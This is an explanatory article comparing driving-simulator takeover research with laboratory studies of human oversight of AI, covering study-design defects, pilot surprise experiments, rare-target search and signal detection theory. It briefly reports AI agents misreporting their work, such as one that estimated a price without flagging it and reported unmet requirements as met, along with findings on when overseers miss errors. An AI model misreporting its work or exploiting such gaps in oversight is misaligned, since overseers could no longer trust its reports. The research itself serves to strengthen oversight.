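# Lessons from driving-simulator validity problems for laboratory studies of human oversight of AI

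## What is wrong with simulator studies of drivers taking over from automation?

Some automated cars can steer, accelerate and brake on their own for long stretches but still need a person to drive when the system meets something it cannot handle. At level 2 (partial automation), the driver has to watch the road the whole time, while at level 3 (conditional automation), the driver may read or watch a film but has to drive again when the car signals. Resuming control is called a takeover, and the signal is a takeover request. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how long takeovers take, nearly all of them in driving simulators, and critics within the field suspect that the results make drivers look more ready than they would be on a road. Their criticisms are relevant to laboratory studies of people supervising AI systems, which are often designed in a similar way.

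### A takeover experiment, step by step

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) set the pattern that most later studies followed. Its 32 participants, BMW employees with a mean age of 27.6, sat in a full car body on a moving platform with a 180-degree projected view. They first had a practice drive, in which they steered by hand, switched the automation on and off, and learned what the takeover request looked and sounded like. In the test drive, the automation drove them along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. The experimenters told participants that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. To draw participants' eyes off the road, the experimenters gave them a visual search task on a screen in 30-second bursts, with a score graph to keep them motivated.

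After about 14 minutes, while the participant was doing the search task, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the instrument panel. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane, revealing an accident in the participant's own lane. Half the participants had 5 seconds before they would hit it, and half had 7. Researchers call this the time budget. Participants could brake hard or swerve into the middle lane, which was free.

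Gold and colleagues measured takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input, which they defined as turning the steering wheel by at least 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal to at least 10% of its travel. With 5 seconds available, participants first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With 7 seconds, those averages rose to 3.10 and 3.65. Participants taking over from automation produced accelerations two to three times as high as those of a comparison group that met the same accident while driving manually, and few looked over their shoulder before changing lane.

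### The critique

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. De Winter later turned against the method. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) re-examined the same studies and concluded that most of this research has little in common with automated driving on real roads.

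They support their case partly with counts from the 129 studies, 96% of which took place in a simulator. For 93% of the reported takeover times, the participant had received a takeover request. In the 91 studies with usable data on duration, driving time including practice had a mean of 50.9 minutes and a median of 36.0, and participants often went through several takeovers in that time.

They contrast this with the automated test vehicles that companies such as Waymo run in the United States with a trained safety driver on board. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, had analysed 159,840 disengagements, meaning occasions when a test vehicle left automated mode, and found that people had started about three-quarters of them. Safety drivers mostly act before any signal comes, whereas simulator participants wait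 for one. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) later found that people started 86% of disengagements on average in the reports that manufacturers filed in California for 2022 and 2023. Safety drivers sometimes disengaged purely out of caution, and only 4% of the reports carried a distinct description of the disengagement, so it is hard to say how many of the interventions were necessary. The figures also do not show how often the automation would have crashed.

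Another part of the critique concerns the logic of the 7-second budget. At 120 km/h a car covers 233 metres in 7 seconds, so its sensors would have to recognise the obstacle from that far away. De Winter and colleagues ask why a car that can do this does not brake or steer around the obstacle itself. If the sensors cannot do it, no request comes, and the driver has to notice the hazard unaided. This is a silent failure, meaning an error that no alarm or request announces. Silent failures do occur in traffic. *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and their Safety Consequences*, a study of everyday driving, recorded 47 safety-critical events with automation in use, and in 13% of them, about six events, the system neither reacted nor warned the driver. Six events are too few to estimate how often silent failures happen.

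Simulator research provides little evidence about drivers in that position. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues reviewed 83 articles in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs* and found few that dealt directly with silent failures. In one experiment that came close, the automation switched off once drivers had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. They needed roughly 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 to steady the car. But Zhang and colleagues found that in experiments comparing takeovers with and without a request, the request saved only 0.58 seconds on average. The two results are hard to reconcile, though they may differ because some failures were more noticeable than others.

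De Winter and colleagues suggest that many laboratories kept to time budgets of 5 or 7 seconds because these gave tidy data for a paper. A shorter budget makes some participants crash, which leaves unusable data, and a longer one produces long and widely varying takeover times.

The critics also printed a table of counterarguments from reviewers and colleagues, with replies, and some of the objections are sound. One is that better technology will issue requests more often, so studying requests is sensible. The critics reply that drivers cannot rely on imperfect requests, and that a car able to issue requests unfailingly could just as well drive itself. The second claim is too strong. A car's map may show roadworks or an exit ahead that the car still cannot handle. The critics accept this elsewhere in the paper, and add that such cases would allow time budgets of 20 seconds or longer. Another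 objection is that takeover studies record much besides speed, including eye movements and driving quality. The critics answer that Gold and colleagues had already done so in 2013. This answer questions the studies' originality but doesn't address whether their measurements are valid. The critics concede that the field has learned a good deal within its own limits, and that they had joined in enthusiastically and might be judging with hindsight.

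The most recent systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, partly supports the critics. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no general takeover time that holds across situations. Researchers who tested fixed time budgets recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the drivers, the scenario and what they counted as a good outcome. Takeover times also have a long right tail, meaning a minority of drivers need far longer than average, so a budget based on the mean is too short for them. Yet Liang and colleagues still recommend high-fidelity simulators for testing very short budgets, because such trials could be dangerous anywhere else.

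### Four defects

The criticism runs together four defects, which could each bend a takeover time in a different way.

Compressed exposure means that participants use a system for minutes or hours, while real users would use it for months. Someone who has used the same automation every day for half a year without trouble may have stopped paying attention, and a long, dull drive makes people drowsy. A 36-minute session leaves little time for either to happen, so the measured takeover times should be too short. Evidence from longer sessions is mixed. McDonald and colleagues describe an experiment in which people detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as a 40-minute automated drive went on, but also several in which tired drivers took over about as fast as alert ones. De Winter and colleagues found a handful of experiments lasting one and a half to three hours in which drivers also grew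 tired but still responded quickly. They point out that participants get faster as they learn during a session, which can hide the effect of fatigue. All of these experiments were still far shorter than months of everyday use.

The next defect, and the best quantified, is that participants expect failures. They know, or soon guess, that the automation will hand over to them. When the same person took over twice, Zhang and colleagues found that the second takeover was 1.00 second faster on average, a large effect given the overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Of the 129 studies, 92 used the same participants in more than one condition, so many of the published averages come from people who had just practised. Cues that let participants anticipate the request cut about another half second, though only a few studies tested this. McDonald and colleagues found effects of repetition in nearly every study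 they reviewed. Practice also made crashes less likely, and the gain in speed shrank with each round. Drivers on the road don't get this practice, whereas even the first takeover in a laboratory usually follows a rehearsal of the signal, as it did for the BMW employees. Gold and colleagues did test each participant only once, to keep learning from affecting the result. Expectation could matter even more where no signal marks the failure, since people then have to look for it.

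A simulator study has no stakes for the participant, because a crash hurts nobody. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people who feel no danger may see no reason to hurry, which would make the measured times too long. Consistent with this, Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from published data on 1,143 takeovers in the cars of four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds of the meta-analysis. But the difference could also be due to distraction, because in 377 of the 520 measurements in the meta-analysis the participant was busy with some other task, whereas a safety driver in a test vehicle is there to watch the road. Researchers cannot easily settle the matter by experiment because, as de Winter and colleagues remark, an ethics board would be unlikely to let anyone repeat the 2013 study in a real car without extreme precautions.

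Simulator studies can have unrepresentative samples, meaning that participants differ from the eventual users in ways that affect the result. Universities tend to recruit students for their simpler simulators, and car companies often recruit their own staff. Employees of a carmaker might trust its technology more than the public does, or understand it better. Young participants might react faster, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on mean takeover time, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. They suggest that takeover times depend more on how drivers choose to respond than on how fast they can. Differences in training are harder to dismiss, because the people who now supervise automated test vehicles do it as a job.

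When calculating mean takeover time, researchers habitually left out participants who did not react before the collision. This makes matters worse whatever the study design, because it excludes the least ready people from a figure that is supposed to describe readiness.

### Absolute and relative validity

A simulator study has absolute validity if it gets the level of performance right. For example, drivers who need 2.7 seconds in the laboratory also need about 2.7 seconds on the road. It has relative validity if it ranks the conditions correctly, even when the level is off. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, holding a phone or tablet lengthened the takeover by 1.33 seconds on average. The true delay on a motorway might be one second or three, but if drivers with a device in their hands are slower there too, the experiments have relative validity, and a rule against handheld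 devices would be well supported. Zhang and colleagues claim about this much for their field, writing that the numbers may not carry over to the road but the direction of the effects still may.

The absolute takeover times are also suspect because they partly depend on how long the experimenter gives drivers to respond. Across the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, takeover times were about 0.27 seconds longer for each extra second of time budget, so they should not be treated as a fixed property of human drivers.

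The ranking of conditions in a simulator can also fail to hold in a real car. In simulators, people who had just taken over from automation tended to respond later and manoeuvre more harshly than people who had been driving manually throughout. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, looked for the same pattern on a test track, with 17 Volvo employees in a real car whose "automation" was a second driver steering from the back seat. The participants had to steer through a mock road-work zone made of cones. After automation they began to steer earlier than after manual driving, or at about the same time, and nobody crashed. Speeds and accelerations rose only slightly. This suggests that the simulator studies had overstated the aftereffects of automation. But the track test was also less demanding, with speeds of about 60 to 70 km/h and a takeover request 5 to 7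 seconds before the cones appeared, and Pipkorn and colleagues could not tell whether the real car or the earlier warning had made the difference.

### What human oversight of AI means

In human oversight of AI, a person (the overseer) watches, checks or approves what an AI system does and has the power to correct or stop it. An overseer's readiness is the probability of noticing a serious AI error in real work and acting on it in time. Takeover studies mainly measure speed, which is only part of readiness. Oversight studies more often measure the detection rate, the share of faulty outputs or actions that people catch.

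Overseeing AI typically takes one of three forms. In the simplest, the AI gives advice and the overseer accepts or rejects it, as when a doctor reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it. A newer form is the permission prompt, in which an AI agent, a program that carries out a job over many steps, stops before an action such as deleting a file and waits for a person to approve or refuse. This is the most similar of the three to a takeover request, although a prompt can appear when nothing is wrong. In the third form, the overseer reviews finished work, such as a report or several hundred lines of code written by the AI. The reviewer may have all afternoon instead of a driver's 7 seconds, but has to work out unaided whether there is a fault and where it is.

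## Do laboratory studies of AI oversight have the same defects?

Most laboratory studies of AI oversight have the same defects, judging by their design. Participants typically spend about an hour with an unfamiliar system, see a high share of wrong outputs and lose nothing if they let one through. In studies of AI advice, they are mostly crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. But the defects don't always occur together. Several recent studies recruited doctors or professional software developers, and at least one observed people supervising AI on their own work.

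### What reviews show about study design

The best general evidence comes from experiments on AI advice, the simplest form of oversight. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed the AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or crowdworkers, and about 45% of the experiments used tasks outside the participants' expertise. Some participants identified birds or solved mazes, while others made decisions that professionals normally make, such as approving loans or prescribing drugs. Half of the papers acknowledge these limits.

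In seven of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI instead of using a working one. Simulation lets them choose which answers are wrong, but the errors they invent may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real system. Most of the experiments measured responses to single pieces of advice, and few tracked how reliance changed as people gained experience with a system.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The takeover studies have no equivalent procedure. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But asking for it makes participants work through every case themselves, which someone with a long queue of AI outputs to approve may never do. The procedure could therefore make people look better at catching errors than they would be at work.

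*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examines stakes, or at least financial ones, by reviewing how researchers paid participants in 97 papers on decisions made with AI, published up to November 2023. The review includes only studies with crowdworkers, so it cannot show how common crowdworkers are. Of the 97 papers, 52 mention a bonus, most often for accuracy. In one case, participants gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. In 36 papers, the researchers gave a purpose for the payment, mainly to make the experiment more like real life, but they rarely explained how they chose the amounts. Only 12 papers discuss how payment may have affected the results, and eight don't mention payment.

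A flat bonus for each correct answer also means that participants lose the same amount whether they miss an AI's error or reject a correct answer. For a doctor who might overlook a tumour, the two mistakes have very different consequences.

In a third review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reached similar conclusions about participants and tasks. They examined 37 studies of AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations, and found too many tasks without a realistic context and too little testing with the systems' intended users. The three reviews probably share some material, so they are not fully independent.

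### Seven studies compared

The reviews mostly cover AI advice. Agents, coding assistants and debates between AIs need a separate look, because researchers study them in more varied ways.

The table below includes two medical experiments. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians an AI that interpreted heart sounds and malfunctioned more and more. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers had simulated the suggestions.

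The other studies are about newer systems. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) asked people who had never used an agent to do everyday tasks with one, such as planning a holiday. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had professional developers write security-related code with and without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had people judge debates between two AIs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people verify an agent's finished work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) serves as a contrast because its researchers watched experienced developers supervise their usual agents on their own coding tasks. In the table, a dash means no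 information.

| Study | Session | Faulty outputs | Warning of errors | Payment | Participants | Whose work was at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 1 hour | 4 of 8 | Had to judge whether each output was correct | — | 12 employees of a technology firm | Nobody's |
| Carro and colleagues | One debate of up to 600 words | One of the two answers, every time | Clear from the format | Paid platform | 507 crowdworkers in five experiments | Nobody's |
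| Schlicker and colleagues | — | Rising during the study | — | — | 48 physicians | Nobody's |
| Dratsch and colleagues, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 50 mammograms | 12 of 50, none in the first 10 | — | — | 27 radiologists | Nobody's |
| Shome and colleagues | 1 hour, two tasks | Whatever the agents got wrong | — | Yes, amount — | 31 newcomers to agents | Nobody's |
| *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* | — | Whatever Copilot got wrong | Told that security would count | — | 44 professional developers | Nobody's |
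| *The Work Behind Delegation* | 90 minutes | Whatever the agents got wrong | — | Gift card worth about $100 to $120 | Experienced developers | Their own |

None of the sessions of known length lasted more than 90 minutes, but participants in a short session can still have long experience with AI. *The Work Behind Delegation* recruited only developers who were already familiar with coding agents, so the researchers could observe habits formed over a much longer time. However, the developers knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

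Participants can learn to expect errors, for example because they have to answer "Is this correct?" after every output or because they see so many wrong outputs. Dratsch and colleagues instead made the first 10 suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, before introducing errors. This is closer to what happens when people come to rely on a system that has worked well, although 10 mammograms are a very short history and 12 errors in the next 40 are a lot.

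Debate is a special case in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. It aims to help people oversee systems that know more than they do. Carro and colleagues chose little-known scientific and technological developments as topics. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns each. About half the judges began with a mistaken view of the topic. The share of judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was false in half the sessions, accuracy did not improve.

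In a debate study, one of the answers is always wrong, and judges can tell this from the format. Someone who used debate for real oversight would be in the same position, so this is as much a feature of the method as a flaw in the experiment. But because the opposing AI points out the error, these studies measure how well people judge which answer is right once there is a dispute, not whether they would notice an error unaided. The same limit applies to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an experiment on COVID-19 claims in which human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate.

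Only the developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* had something of their own to lose. Where details are available, the studies mostly compensated people for taking part. The students who tested a coding agent for *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), for example, received course credit for about two hours of their time.

A sample is representative if it resembles the people who would oversee the AI in practice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that overseers are typically experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. The medical and security studies recruited from the right professions. Carro and colleagues used crowdworkers, but they wanted judges without expertise because debate is meant for cases where the judge knows less than the AI. Using crowdworkers is harder to justify when the task is prescribing drugs.

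### Microsoft Research's verification studies

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm in one-hour sessions. All three concerned Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files for its user. As it works, it produces a trace, a record of its plan and actions with screenshots of the pages it visits. The researchers wanted to know whether people could use the trace to find the agent's mistakes.

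In the first study, participants gave the agent three errands at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The researchers had picked errands that the agent sometimes got wrong. Among completed attempts, the participant and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

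The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, and a cited summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and which assumptions the agent had made. For each format, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one. They identified 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each format had its own tasks, so part of the difference may be due to some tasks being harder. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

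For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and compared it with the standard trace, using 12 new participants. They asked participants to imagine that they had given the agent a task and returned to find it finished. Each participant judged two right and two wrong answers with each display and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants could search the web freely. A timer turned red after five minutes, but they didn't have to stop.

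Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the standard trace. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Confidence also rose, most of all when participants accepted a wrong answer, from an average of 3.6 to 4.8. The effect sizes (Hedges' g, in standard deviations) were 0.65 for faster error finding, 0.18 for accuracy and 0.85 for confidence in accepted wrong answers. With 12 participants, all of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for speed and accuracy include zero, and the one for confidence in wrong answers, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it.

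The accuracy figure combines catching wrong answers with accepting right ones, and the two matter differently for oversight. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with the standard trace and the same number with the new display. The whole gain in accuracy came from the right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two (8%) with the standard trace and none with the new display. A team that looked only at accuracy might adopt the new display as a safety improvement, although its users caught no more errors and felt surer about the ones they missed.

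This third study has all four defects. Participants had an hour with an interface that several found hard to learn. They had to question every answer, and half the answers were wrong. The tasks were imaginary, so missing an error had no consequences. The researchers note that their participants, employees of a technology firm who already used agents, do not represent the wider public.

The 54% probably overestimates everyday readiness. Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, and several said that they would not make that effort in everyday life, especially when little depended on it. The unfamiliar display and the timer may have lowered the figure, but probably not by enough to offset this.

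The comparison between the two displays is safer, because the same people used both under the same conditions. Still, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that redoing the tasks made the results for the two displays more alike. People who check an answer from scratch don't depend much on the display. In ordinary use they would depend on it more, so the new display might help them more, or the confidence it adds might do more harm. The researchers had also written the annotations by hand. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported as met, even if the report was false, and the researchers suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

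### How AI oversight differs from driving

Physical fidelity is a smaller problem for AI studies than for driving simulators. A simulator has to imitate a road, and drivers can tell the difference, but an AI study can use the real product, as Shome and colleagues did with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Laboratory studies usually leave out the other work people do while using an AI. Most participants in the first Microsoft study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, whereas those in the third had nothing to do but check its answers.

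Laboratory tasks also tend to cover only part of the job. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. An experiment that begins with a finished answer leaves out everything developers do to prevent errors. Such an experiment could make overseers look less ready than they are, since a well-chosen limit may stop a harmful action before anyone has to notice it.

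Time pressure is different too. Someone reviewing finished work usually has more than a few seconds and can undo some mistakes, so takeover times cannot be converted into a standard for reviewing AI work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, includes a proposal for checkpoints that developers could return to, so that they would not have to catch every problem before approving an action. Some oversight does happen live, and the driving research applies more directly there. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions because the page changed so fast.

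The comparison is least favourable to AI oversight on silent failures. Takeover studies seldom include them, but an AI agent that invents a ticket price gives no signal, and its report looks the same as a correct one. Researchers on AI oversight do study such errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded the gaze and physiological signals of 36 people as they worked with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes silently flawed and sometimes visibly failing. But when an experimenter asks after each output whether it is correct, the question prompts people to pay attention at that moment, much as a takeover request does, though it doesn't show them where to look.

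In real projects, even an explicit check can miss a silent failure. Some developers in Dhanorkar's study treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but tests can't catch a fault they don't cover.

The deepest difference is that an attentive overseer may still be unable to tell that something is wrong. A driver who looks up and sees a crashed car knows that it is an obstacle, but someone who reads an AI's whole analysis may not know that it rests on a false assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge an autonomous agent's full output directly. Omissions are particularly hard to detect. One participant in the third Microsoft study could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

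It helps to split readiness into three probabilities and multiply them:

*readiness = P(checks the output) × P(recognises the error, having checked) × P(acts in time, having recognised it)*

Suppose that overseers recognise 60% of serious errors when they check carefully, and that they always act in time. If they check half of all faulty outputs, their readiness is 30%. Checking every faulty output would raise it only to 60%. Short sessions, expected failures and missing stakes mainly affect how often overseers check, while the choice of participants has a large effect on how often they recognise an error when they do. In takeover research, the probability of recognising a problem after checking is usually close to 1, so researchers could concentrate on attention and speed.

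Existing studies rarely separate lack of knowledge from inattention. The developers in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* knew that the researchers would evaluate security, yet none wrote fully secure code, with or without Copilot. Many did not realise that their code was insecure, which suggests a lack of knowledge. But few had explicitly considered security while working with Copilot, so inattention also played a part. By contrast, the physicians in the heart-sound experiment were evidently able to do better than the AI they followed. Their diagnoses got worse as the AI got worse, even when they had to commit to a classification first and even when their own performance was better than the AI's.

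The two probabilities can also affect each other. People defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. If so, overseers check least where they are already unlikely to recognise an error.

However, a laboratory can underestimate how well people recognize an AI's mistakes. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 orthopaedic physicians on the same 40 cases before and after they saw an AI's suggestions. They were not allowed to consult textbooks, guidelines or online sources between the two rounds, so that other information would not affect the comparison. In a hospital, a doctor who doubted the AI could look the disease up or ask a colleague.

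## Do people catch more AI errors when they expect them?

People usually catch more errors when they expect them, and participants in laboratory studies often expect them. Someone who supervises a fairly reliable AI at work has much less reason to. The best evidence on how much expectation matters comes from aviation and visual search, because researchers there have changed what people expected and measured the result. There is less direct evidence on AI oversight, but a recent experiment with a coding agent also suggests that people catch more errors when they expect them.

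### A single unannounced failure

The simplest way to stop participants from learning to expect failures is a single-failure design, in which each participant sees one unannounced failure after a run of correct performance. Anyone who sees a second failure already knows that the system can fail, which is probably part of why drivers in simulators were one second faster at their second takeover.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used this design with a flight simulation. One group did a tracking task, managed fuel and watched the status of the engines at the same time. Another group only watched the engines, and a third did a simple vigilance task on a screen. The group with three tasks was worse at noticing the single automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. In that group and in the simple vigilance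 group, more people noticed the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes of the half-hour session than in the last 10. The group that only watched the engines did equally well at both times.

So some people became less watchful after only half an hour without a failure, whereas at work complacency could build up over months. The group that did not become less watchful most resembles participants in AI oversight studies, who typically have nothing to do except check the AI. Someone who reviews an agent's work between meetings is more like the group with three tasks.

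The experiment had no condition in which participants knew that a failure was coming, so it can't show how much a warning would have helped. The design also requires many participants for a precise estimate, because each one supplies only one yes or no. If 18 of 36 people notice the failure, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 34% to 66%. This may be why researchers prefer to show each participant many errors, even though each error makes the next one less surprising.

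### Pilots in drills and in surprises

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies regularly, so researchers can compare how the same pilots handle an emergency when they expect it and when they don't. Casner, Geven and Williams did this with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training. When the same emergencies came up in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. An examiner who watched only the drills would therefore have judged all 18 ready. Casner explained that people in a drill know exactly what is coming and when.

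Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that the 747 study did not check whether the pilots were surprised. They ran a more tightly controlled comparison with 20 airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours. The pilots first learned and practised how to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. They then met the same stall twice. One time, the experimenters told them it would happen when they crossed a landmark. The other time, the pilots thought the stall exercises were over and a separate experiment on spatial disorientation had begun. This surprise stall came while they were looking away from the flight displays to rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first and half had it second.

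Landman and colleagues scored each recovery on four criteria, such as whether the pilot pushed the nose down first. When the stall came as a surprise, 14 of the 20 pilots met fewer criteria than when they expected it, and six met the same number. In total, the pilots met 27 fewer criteria out of a possible 80. Part of the drop may be due to distraction, since the pilots were looking elsewhere only when the surprise stall began. All of them still recovered from it without losing a dramatic amount of height.

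The same research group then tested whether less predictable training would help. Two groups of 10 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures. One group always knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times in a row. The other practised the failures in mixed order and under varying conditions, and at first knew only that something would go wrong. Afterwards, all the pilots flew a circuit in which, without warning, an engine lost power and the rudder then became much less effective. Nine of the 10 pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the 10 with predictable training.

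The groups did about equally well on every other test. One was a landing with an announced rudder failure, which mainly measured how well they handled the aircraft. Another was an unannounced airspeed indicator fault, which neither group had practised. So the difference in training showed only when a surprise called for what the pilots had practised. During the practice session, the pilots with predictable training had even named some of the failures faster. With 10 pilots in each group, the true size of the advantage is uncertain, but a difference of nine landings to two is hard to attribute to chance.

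This is a problem for relative as well as absolute validity. If overseers in a study know that an error is coming, the study may overstate how many errors they would catch at work, and may fail to show which kind of training prepares them better.

The comparison with AI oversight is limited, though, because pilots can feel an aircraft stall. The pilots in these experiments mostly had trouble understanding the problem and responding to it, whereas overseers of AI more often fail earlier, because they don't notice that anything is wrong.

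### Rare targets

Visual search experiments test whether people notice a target in an image, such as a banned item in an X-ray of a bag. Participants look through each image and say whether the target is there. The share of images with a target, called prevalence, corresponds to the AI's error rate in an oversight task.

In a standard laboratory search task, half the images contain a target. In North American breast cancer screening, there are three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. People, including professionals, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which participants' miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of the images as when they appeared in 50%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence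 visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when prevalence is 10% or below.

The most convincing demonstration took place in a working hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained about as rare as usual. Later, six radiologists read all 100 cases together, with cancer in half of them. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in ordinary work than in the later reading. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the experiment for a miss rate of up to 30% in practice.

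The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the later session, the radiologists presumably knew they were taking part in research and that no patient was waiting for the result. The absence of a patient should, if anything, have made them less careful, but they still found more of the cancers.

### Why a low error rate leads to more misses

Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions, explains how people can miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they are just as able to recognise them.

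Suppose each AI output strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some sound outputs look odd. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for sound outputs and another bell curve, equally wide but further to the right, for faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the overseer can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and at a d′ of 2, the curves overlap only moderately.

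The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the overseer starts to reject outputs. If *k* is this level, measured from the average sound output, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, then:

*detection rate = Φ(d′ − k)*

*false rejection rate = Φ(−k)*

An overseer who lowers the criterion catches more errors but also rejects more sound work. Only a higher d′ can improve one rate without worsening the other.

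The best place for the criterion depends on how common errors are and on what each outcome is worth. An ideal overseer rejects an output when the impression it makes is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one, where

*β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false rejection) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]*

and *p* is the error rate. The first bracket gives the odds that an output is sound before the overseer has looked at it. The second compares what is at stake when the output is sound with what is at stake when it is faulty. With bell curves of equal width, the corresponding criterion is *k* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

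The table applies the formula to an overseer with a d′ of 2. "Weight of an error" is how many times higher the stakes are for a faulty output than for a sound one, which is the reciprocal of the second bracket.

| Error rate | Weight of an error | β | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 46.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 9.7% | 0.05% |
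| 1% | 50 | 1.98 | 74.5% | 9.0% |

If missing an error and rejecting a sound output are equally bad, an ideal overseer with the same skill catches 84% of errors when half the outputs are faulty but only about 10% when one in a hundred is. Among 1,000 outputs with 10 errors, this overseer misses nine errors and rejects about one sound output in every two such batches. If the overseer kept the criterion that was right for a 50% error rate, they would miss only one or two errors but reject 157 sound outputs, which is a far worse result overall.

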